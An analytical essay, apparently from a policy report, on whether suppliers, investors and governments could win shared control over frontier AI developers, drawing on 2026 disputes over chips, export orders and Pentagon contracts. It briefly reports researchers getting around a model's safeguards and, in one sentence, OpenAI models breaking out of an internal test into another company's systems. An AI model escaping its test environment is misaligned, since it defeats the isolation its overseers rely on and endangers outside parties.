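By early 2026, Nvidia's staged investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI had become a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the new investment would not depend on milestones, so Nvidia lost the chance to hold back the next payment. But the original plan would mostly have encouraged OpenAI to install more Nvidia chips, since OpenAI would have earned the money by doing so.

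Nvidia also supports OpenAI by guaranteeing other companies' debts. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia cut a planned $250 billion backstop to under $120 billion in August 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) puts Nvidia's support for the first phase of a site in Pike County, Ohio, at up to $105 billion. OpenAI has agreed to secure up to about 8 gigawatts of capacity there, with the first 0.8 gigawatts due by 2028.

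A guarantor has the most influence before it signs. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company examines a customer's strength and plans before helping to finance a data centre. It could also ask about safety then. After signing, threatening to withhold chips from OpenAI would raise the risk that Nvidia had to honour its guarantee. Osmonbekov quotes the analyst James Kisner, who calls Nvidia "double exposed" because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments.

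In return for this risk, Nvidia gets buyers for its chips, a share of AI firms' gains and probably some early knowledge of their plans. It has announced no right to veto what OpenAI trains or releases, and its shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Broadcom has also chosen a financial return. Its notes to Anthropic carry 9 per cent interest, which accumulates instead of being due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once, the first year's interest would be about $3.8 billion.

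### The United States cuts off Chinese developers

A government can order every company in the supply chain to check its customers, which avoids much of the difficulty of tracing chips. The United States took this approach on 19 November 2026 with a rule on overseas data centres, where Chinese firms had been renting Nvidia chips they could not lawfully import.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a US licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies worldwide and covers later transfers and changes of use, so a seller cannot avoid it by first supplying an innocent customer. Sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now also generally requires a licence,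 with an exception for companies based in the United States.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Data centres that share their workload count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large Chinese customer's work across many small sites. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

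The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expected its usual gap of about six months between major releases to grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI might have to delay its next flagship model into 2027.

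The estimate for Moonshot comes from unnamed people and concerns a complete cut-off that had not yet happened. American firms had also become better at stopping distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers, so a lack of compute is not the only thing slowing Chinese developers. But Moonshot was clearly short of compute already. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that the company paused new subscriptions in July because it could not meet demand. The model that attracted those subscribers had come close to leading American systems despite Moonshot's limited computing resources, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). The chip shortage seems to have limited the number of people Moonshot could serve more than the quality of the model it could build.

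The data centres that would have to turn Chinese customers away may not lose much. The Business Times reported that some in Asia had begun approaching American clients by late November. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by only 7 per cent from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour.

A developer might concede a lot to avoid a doubling of the time between its releases. But the US government's stated aim was to deny access, not to win a say over Moonshot's models. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

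Licences can carry conditions, however. In January 2026 the United States stopped refusing licences by default for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie, exporters could get a case-by-case review if they had the chips tested in the United States, certified that there was enough supply there, and took precautions over who would use them. A government could also require the buyer to let outside inspectors test any large model it trained.

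### What other chipmaking countries could demand

The Netherlands could refuse export licences for ASML's machines, and Taiwan could do the same for TSMC's chips. South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive chemicals needed for advanced chipmaking. These governments might ask for guaranteed access to the best models, a role for their own experts in safety tests, or a vote on whether a developer releases a dangerous system.

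The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have mostly used their export controls to help the United States. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 under American pressure, and in 2023 it and Japan agreed to restrict exports of other chipmaking tools. When these governments have acted for themselves, the results have been mixed. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, after South Africa asked for talks.

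Japan tried for longer. In 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals that South Korea needed. South Korea held out and found other suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to pay victims through a domestic fund. The president wanted better relations with Japan anyway, so the shortage may have had little to do with the proposal.

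Any of these countries would also have to consider how the United States could retaliate. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and TSMC relies on American equipment and design software. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix need annual American licences to ship chipmaking tools to their plants in China, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. If the Dutch government blocked ASML's exports to win a say over OpenAI, American retaliation could halt the production of new machines long before OpenAI ran short of chips.

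A joint demand would be stronger, since the United States would find it hard to punish four allies that supply so much of its chip industry. Each ally could still get a better deal by settling separately. The allies would probably have the best chance with a request the American government did not much mind, such as joining safety tests, and a much smaller chance of winning a veto over American models.

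China has shown that a government can win concessions by restricting supplies that other countries need. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. Squire Patton Boggs reports that China then suspended the controls, and in exchange the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year. That rule had extended export restrictions to many companies owned by blacklisted firms. The exchange gave China temporary relief from the rule but no say in future US export rules.

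### How using a chokepoint weakens it

Using a chokepoint gives its targets a reason to find a way round it. In the abstract of their paper, Farrell and Newman raise the "potential overuse" of these tools and the response of targeted states. China's response to chip controls is the best evidence of this so far.

Buyers can start by stockpiling. Huawei rushed to stockpile chips before the American deadline in 2020. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in the first half of 2024, as Chinese factories bought older machines while they still could. Weak demand elsewhere explains part of that rise. Stockpiled machines stay useful much longer than stockpiled AI chips, which newer designs soon overtake.

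Buyers can also use intermediaries. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The November rule covers some of these routes, but each new rule contains more definitions that companies can try to work around.

Replacing a supplier takes longer. In August 2023, three years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese foundry. SMIC used older lithography machines to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and produces more defective chips. Huawei has since become a large supplier of AI accelerators in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

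Chinese customers may not return when export controls loosen. After the United States again allowed sales of one weaker Nvidia chip in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, even though the rules have allowed some licences since January 2026. Threatening to withhold Nvidia's chips gives less leverage over companies whose government already wants them to buy elsewhere.

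Rival factories take the longest to build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. It could generate the light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

So far the export controls have weakened more slowly than some critics expected. Introl, a data-centre services company, concluded in early 2026 that the compute gap between the United States and China had grown under the controls. Moonshot still needed rented Nvidia chips four years after the first broad controls. Z.AI has tried to manage with less compute, and says its GLM-5.4 model performs as well as models about three times its size.

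Even without such a threat, American developers have begun to look for alternatives, as OpenAI's chip deals show. A developer worried about TSMC could pay Samsung or Intel to expand, much as Tesla did in July 2025 when it ordered $16.5 billion of AI chips from a Samsung plant in Texas. TSMC would then have a few years to use its leverage before the new capacity was ready.

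## Governments: licences, contracts and permits for electricity and land

At least three times since 2024, American officials have demanded a say over how a frontier developer releases its models or what customers may do with them. No chipmaker or cloud company has publicly made such a demand. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models until the company made promises that also covered future ones. The Pentagon tried and failed to make Anthropic drop its last limits on military use. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to OpenAI's restructuring only after it accepted safety terms.

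### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

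Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as a first for American export-control powers. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

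The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon took the finding to the White House, though some suggest it told Anthropic first. Amazon had a lot to lose by harming Anthropic, which had brought in more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. But Amazon also sells competing models, so it may have been happy to see a rival in trouble. Or its researchers may simply have been alarmed by what they found.

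Whatever its motive, Amazon affected a model's release without cutting off the developer's access to computers. A supplier that sees a problem in a model can report it to a government with the power to act, but it cannot control what the government does next. In this case, the shutdown also removed Fable from Amazon's own cloud.

Before issuing the order, officials had apparently asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted those requests. Anthropic complied with the order the day it arrived, but argued in public that the flaw was minor and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It also sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend.

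After two weeks of talks, the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter of 26 June did not mention any change for Fable. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter for Fable, which also blocked harmless requests more often.

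Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department could bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

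Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists more commitments. Government evaluators would get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and could test the safeguards as well as the models. Anthropic would lend them technical staff and provide compute for government research. Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the shutdown added.

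None of the published commitments gives the government a contractual veto over releases, but it may not need one while it can reimpose the controls. Anthropic got no announced guarantee against another overnight shutdown. The settlement therefore gave one government department strong influence over Anthropic's releases without the mutual guarantees of a pact. A later commerce secretary could use that influence to demand better safety tests or to pursue aims unrelated to safety.

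The order may also have influenced other developers. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved customers. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused such a request, and it complied, although Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

### Security measure or political pressure

There is a good case that officials were worried about security. Three days after a powerful hacking tool was released, they had a report from a major technology company that the tool's safeguards could fail. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary scheme for testing such models, but no law required developers to wait for approval. Export controls were a quick way to act. The department restored defenders' access to Mythos first and lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic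 changed its safeguards, which makes sense if the aim was to stop attackers. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic.

Others were suspicious of the timing and the choice of target. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, posted that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to throw the company out. Anthropic found that several older or competing models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, yet those models stayed on sale. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, argued that the shutdown also hurt companies that used the models to find flaws in their own software.

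A ban on foreigners is also an odd response to a flaw that an American criminal could exploit. The ban may reflect the law available to officials more than their intentions, because export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners.

Much of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Anthropic reported that the government's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the danger probably did not justify shutting down the model overnight, though it could still have justified asking for a better filter. Officials may well have had a real concern and also been more willing to use a harsh measure against a company they already disliked. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* described the resulting system as ad hoc, with the government's role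 in testing new models still unsettled.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control. Anthropic had only these written terms to enforce the limits, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor shut it down remotely.

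In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes months of polite emails in which the two sides exchanged draft contract language and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

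At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the terms. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was indispensable.

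Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, the older of which Congress had written to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, a Pentagon official who had justified the designation emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

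Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions.

| Government action | Effect | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked it |
| Hegseth's order of 27 February | Barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked it |
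| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down on 27 August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law | Kept Claude out of covered Pentagon contracts, including work by subcontractors | Appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that the company had held high security clearances for years with the same restrictions in place, and that officials kept seeking its help after calling it a threat. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

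The appeals court majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done. The majority also worried that a model with too many constraints could stop working during a military operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) had similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vital supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

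On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon is still excluding Claude from the contracts covered by the 2018 law, and Anthropic has not dropped its two prohibitions.

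### Why only one of the threats worked

The agreement that the Pentagon threatened was a small part of Anthropic's business, worth far less than the short-term compute Anthropic took in a single quarter. The wider ban on contractors could have done much more damage, and Anthropic told the court it might lose several billion dollars of revenue that year. But Lin suspended that ban on 26 March, within a month. The Commerce Department's order, by contrast, closed Anthropic's newest products to every customer on the day it arrived.

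Refusing the Pentagon may even have helped Anthropic with the public. According to an April appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Amodei told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the app store. He also said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. The company had reason to emphasise its losses in court and minimise them elsewhere, so neither account establishes how much the dispute cost. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so they were evidently not very worried.

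The demands were also very different. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up two limits it considered central to its purpose. The Commerce Department wanted better safeguards and more cooperation on testing, which Anthropic already supported in principle. Anthropic had even said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law set out a fair process. An offer to drop the prohibition on autonomous weapons in return for Fable would have been a much better test of the strength of the June threat.

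A third difference was time pressure. In June, Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market listing, and each week of the shutdown made the risk to investors look worse. Bove notes that continued hostility could have threatened the listing. The Pentagon dispute moved more slowly, through the courts, and Anthropic could keep selling to most of its customers in the meantime.

The Pentagon also came to need Anthropic less. At the start of the dispute, Claude was one of the few models available for classified work, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran and that some officials privately wanted to keep it. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" within hours of Trump's ban. The Pentagon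 had agreements with seven AI companies by 1 May, and by mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

With other suppliers available, the Pentagon had little reason to compromise. But the new deals may not have removed every limit. *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* (Whitford, 2026) cites a source who said the Pentagon had promised to follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and to respect Americans' rights.

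Anthropic was the supplier here, and it insisted on a lasting say over how its customer used a scarce product. Chipmakers and cloud companies would have to do much the same to win shared control over AI. Anthropic lost the business rather than drop its terms, and it still could not enforce them because its competitors did not insist on the same ones. A cloud company that made safety demands could likewise lose a developer to Oracle or CoreWeave.

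### What OpenAI accepted in order to restructure

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had legal authority over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state.

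OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. She hired independent lawyers and financial advisers and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In 2025, after both pressed for changes, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. The attorneys general then spent months negotiating the details.

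The attorneys general had a strong position because OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars from investors if it could not restructure. They could have sued to stop the deal, and delay would have done them very little harm.

California had something to lose, though, because OpenAI could move its headquarters elsewhere. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI keeps the headquarters in the state and discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it moves either headquarters away. The Attorney General was therefore bargaining partly for the local benefits that states usually seek from large employers.

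The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that, under the main safety terms, a committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to reduce risk, including halting a model's release. It can do so even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

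The nonprofit can also remove the company directors it appoints. It must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission, sell control of the company or reduce its own rights as a nonprofit. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a proposal and charge OpenAI the reasonable cost. Senior members of the company must be available to meet his office every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and a state court in San Francisco settles disputes.

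This is closer to shared control than anything else outsiders have openly obtained from a frontier developer. It lasts beyond a single release, and OpenAI cannot cancel it at will. But neither attorney general can order OpenAI to hold back a model. They can only try to make sure people inside OpenAI keep the power to do so.

Those people may be reluctant to use it. Directors may sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, and Delaware required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board after the first year. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, so the attorneys general mostly preserved an existing check. The nonprofit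 can also give up the special shares that its control of the company depends on.

A power to halt releases would also fail to prevent some dangers that arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame weak isolation and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards during the test. OpenAI's committee oversees safety in development, so it could examine such tests, but it would have to act well before anyone asked it to approve a release.

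### Electricity and local permits

Electricity companies and local governments have made many demands of data-centre builders, mostly about money, reliability and nuisance. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator let the utility AEP Ohio charge large new data centres for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The total capacity of data centres proposed to the utility then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The rule apparently drove away speculative projects, and it protected other customers from paying for unneeded power lines.

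Texas passed a law in 2025 that makes large new electricity users install equipment so that the grid operator can cut their power in an emergency. In December 2025, Ireland's regulator decided that new data centres must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand, after years in which very few could connect to the grid around Dublin. Both rules affect when and where computers run, but neither depends on whether an AI model has passed safety tests.

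Residents have more often tried to stop projects. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted about $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre whose planned use of water and power had angered residents. The refusal led the builder to switch to a cooling system that needed much less water, but the council could not stop the builder from pursuing the project outside the city.

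Saline Township, a small farming community in Michigan, faced a similar choice over a site for OpenAI and Oracle. Its board refused to rezone the land in September 2025. The builder and the landowners sued, and the township settled within weeks because it feared an expensive defeat. It got about $14 million for fire services, farmland and community projects, along with limits on noise and water use. It asked for nothing that would affect OpenAI's models.

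It would have had trouble doing so, because a court would probably have struck down such a condition. The applicant for a permit is often a property company or a cloud provider, not the AI developer. Localities also compete for these projects, and more than 30 American states offer tax breaks to attract them. Most residents care more about their bills and water supply than about who should approve new AI models.

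Developers can reduce their dependence on the grid by generating power on site, but they may still need a regulator's permission. When xAI opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, it used gas turbines because the local utility could not supply enough power in time. Residents and civil-rights groups objected to the pollution. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI the permit it needed for 15 turbines, with limits on emissions.

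It also needed turbines, and only a few companies make the largest ones. By late 2025 a new customer could expect to wait several years for delivery. A developer that leaves the grid may therefore depend on a manufacturer that can choose its customers, instead of a utility that must serve it. The manufacturers have used the shortage to raise prices and take deposits, much as the memory makers have.

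National politicians have tried to use data centres as leverage over AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in building them, partly to give democracies time to catch up with the technology. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop new AI data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. Congress has not passed the bill. Such a law could put pressure on developers because they could not avoid it by moving elsewhere in the country, though they could still build abroad.

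### Countries that host data centres

The United Arab Emirates is probably the most important foreign host so far. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI. One gigawatt is more than half the power all of OpenAI's computers drew at the end of 2025, but only a small part of the capacity OpenAI has since announced.

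The Emirates wanted advanced chips, a domestic AI industry and access to good models. In return, they offered land, energy and a lot of money, including investment in American data centres. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Neither the campus agreement nor these investments came with an announced right to decide what the developers train or release.

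The Emirati government may have some influence over how OpenAI's products behave in the country. Semafor reported in early 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirates, which might restrict some content. The value of shared control depends on the purposes of those who hold it, and a host government that gained such influence over AI could use it to censor criticism of its rulers.

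A host government can threaten to cut the power or seize the machines once they are running. This threat is weak in the Emirates because the chips need American export licences, which the United States could refuse for replacements. The June order showed that the United States can also withdraw the models. OpenAI could move much of its work to data centres elsewhere, although it might struggle to replace a gigawatt of capacity quickly while compute is scarce.

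Host countries may now ask for protection against another American shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models, pool their resources and keep open-weight models in reserve. A country with spare electricity could plausibly offer it in exchange for such a guarantee. But OpenAI or Anthropic could not honour the guarantee if the American government forbade it, so the host would need a promise from that government too.

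The European Union can put pressure on developers through access to its market, wherever their data centres are. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, require providers to reduce serious risks, restrict models' availability or withdraw them from the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

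## Whether outsiders would ask for shared control

A chipmaker can seek a higher price from an AI firm just by naming one, but to veto dangerous models it would need staff who could recognise a dangerous model, a contract that defined one, and a willingness to lose business by saying no. Outsiders may therefore have plenty of leverage and never ask for shared control.

### A ladder of concessions

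The concessions in the table start with those that leave a developer's decisions alone and end with those that reach furthest into them.

| Concession | What the outsider gains | Nearest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Better prices or terms | Money | Broadcom earns 9 per cent interest on its notes to Anthropic |
| Privileged access | Early or special use of models | Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 |
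| Information | Knowledge of the developer's plans and risks | Cloud partners see sensitive technical and business information |
| Inspection | A chance to test models and examine records | US government evaluators test Anthropic's models before release |
| Veto over particular acts | Power to stop a release, for example | The Commerce Department can restrict Anthropic's models again |
| Board vote | A part in every major decision | Investors elected one of Anthropic's seven directors until it went public |
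| A say for the wider public | Influence for people who supply nothing | None, since the public does not choose the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit |

Apart from that one board seat, investors and suppliers have not gone beyond the first three rows of the table, but governments have. Only the last three rows could amount to shared control, because a developer can disregard an inspector's warning.

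The order is rough. One director out of seven can lose every vote, so a narrow veto that a court would enforce might be worth more than a board seat. An outsider also needs some of the lower-ranked concessions to use the higher-ranked ones, since it would have trouble judging when to block a model it had never inspected.

### What investors and suppliers want

Most venture capital funds have to return their backers' money within about ten years, so they already plan to sell when they invest. An owner who intends to sell gains little from a veto over an AI firm's releases, and the veto might put off the next buyer.

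*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors in frontier AI have already paid for many of the data centres and expect rapid growth from the rest, so they will not let developers slow down. That may be too strong. Dario Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier in September 2026, and two months later investors still bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares. They may have agreed with him or doubted that he would slow down.

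Suppliers mainly want sales, much as the banks that lent to South Africa and Poland wanted repayment. Some suppliers also compete with the developers. A cloud company with its own models would gain whenever it delayed a rival's release, so the rival would have good reason to distrust its safety objections. Competition authorities might distrust those objections too. TSMC would be easier to believe because it sells no AI models, but it has less experience testing them.

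Control can also bring legal liability. In 1981 the Minnesota Supreme Court held the grain company Cargill liable for about $2 million that a small grain business owed to farmers. Cargill had lent the business money, bought most of its grain and gradually taken a large part in running it. A cloud company that approved each of a developer's releases might face similar claims if one of the models caused harm. It can avoid most of that risk by renting out machines and leaving the decisions to the developer.

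Insurers have a more direct reason to care about safety, because they pay when something they cover goes wrong. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could also send inspectors, and refuse to cover a developer that kept them out. But an insurer cares only about losses up to the limit of its policy. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, a $1 trillion disaster is no worse for the insurer than a $1 billion one.

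### Governments, and control that only changes hands

Governments are responsible for public safety, so they have a reason to ask for more than suppliers do. They also want AI for their armies, intelligence agencies and public services, so a government may use its leverage to take control for itself instead of sharing it.

Control becomes shared when a decision needs the agreement of more independent parties than before, whereas one party taking over a decision from another only transfers control.

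Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI model under a contract that forbids mass surveillance of the country's own citizens. The ministry and the developer would both have to agree before such surveillance could lawfully go ahead. The ministry then threatens to cancel the contract and wins unrestricted use of the model. An outsider has used its leverage to take some control over AI from a private company, but now only the ministry has to agree to the surveillance. The Pentagon demanded much the same from Anthropic when it insisted on "all lawful uses".

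The ministry could reasonably reply that voters can remove a government but not a company's founders, and that many people would not want a private firm to decide what their country's army may do. In a healthy democracy, a judge may also have to approve the ministry's surveillance, and the legislature can refuse to pay for a weapon. If those checks work, several public bodies still share control after the developer has lost its say.

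They can work only if those bodies find out how the ministry uses the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that defence and intelligence systems are the most likely to do irreversible harm and that the public is least likely to see their records. They propose that every military programme using frontier AI keep a record of its decisions, and that the record's existence be public even if its contents are secret. A useful test of the ministry's victory is whether anyone outside it could learn about a particular use of the model and stop it.

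A government's power to stop a model's release spreads control over the model, whereas a power to use it freely concentrates control. Since the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic has in practice needed the Commerce Department's tolerance to release a model, so one more party can refuse. But a government with both powers could keep a model from everyone else while using it without limits, which would concentrate control more than leaving it with the company.

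### Pension funds and other owners of the whole economy

The investors most likely to want shared control are large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings. They own small stakes in thousands of companies, so they cannot easily escape harm to the economy as a whole.

Suppose a fund has $1 trillion, with 2 per cent in one AI developer and the rest spread across other companies. Releasing a risky model early would raise the developer's value by 10 per cent but, because it might cause a serious accident, lower the expected value of the fund's other holdings by 0.3 per cent. The fund would gain $2 billion on the developer and lose $2.94 billion on the rest, for a net expected loss of $940 million. An investor that owned only the developer would gain 10 per cent and want the release to go ahead.

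Such a fund also gains little when one developer beats another to a release, because it often owns shares in both or in their parent companies. It should therefore be less keen on a race than the founders are. But if it expected an early release to raise the value of its other companies by 0.3 per cent, it would have more reason to hurry than the developer's other investors.

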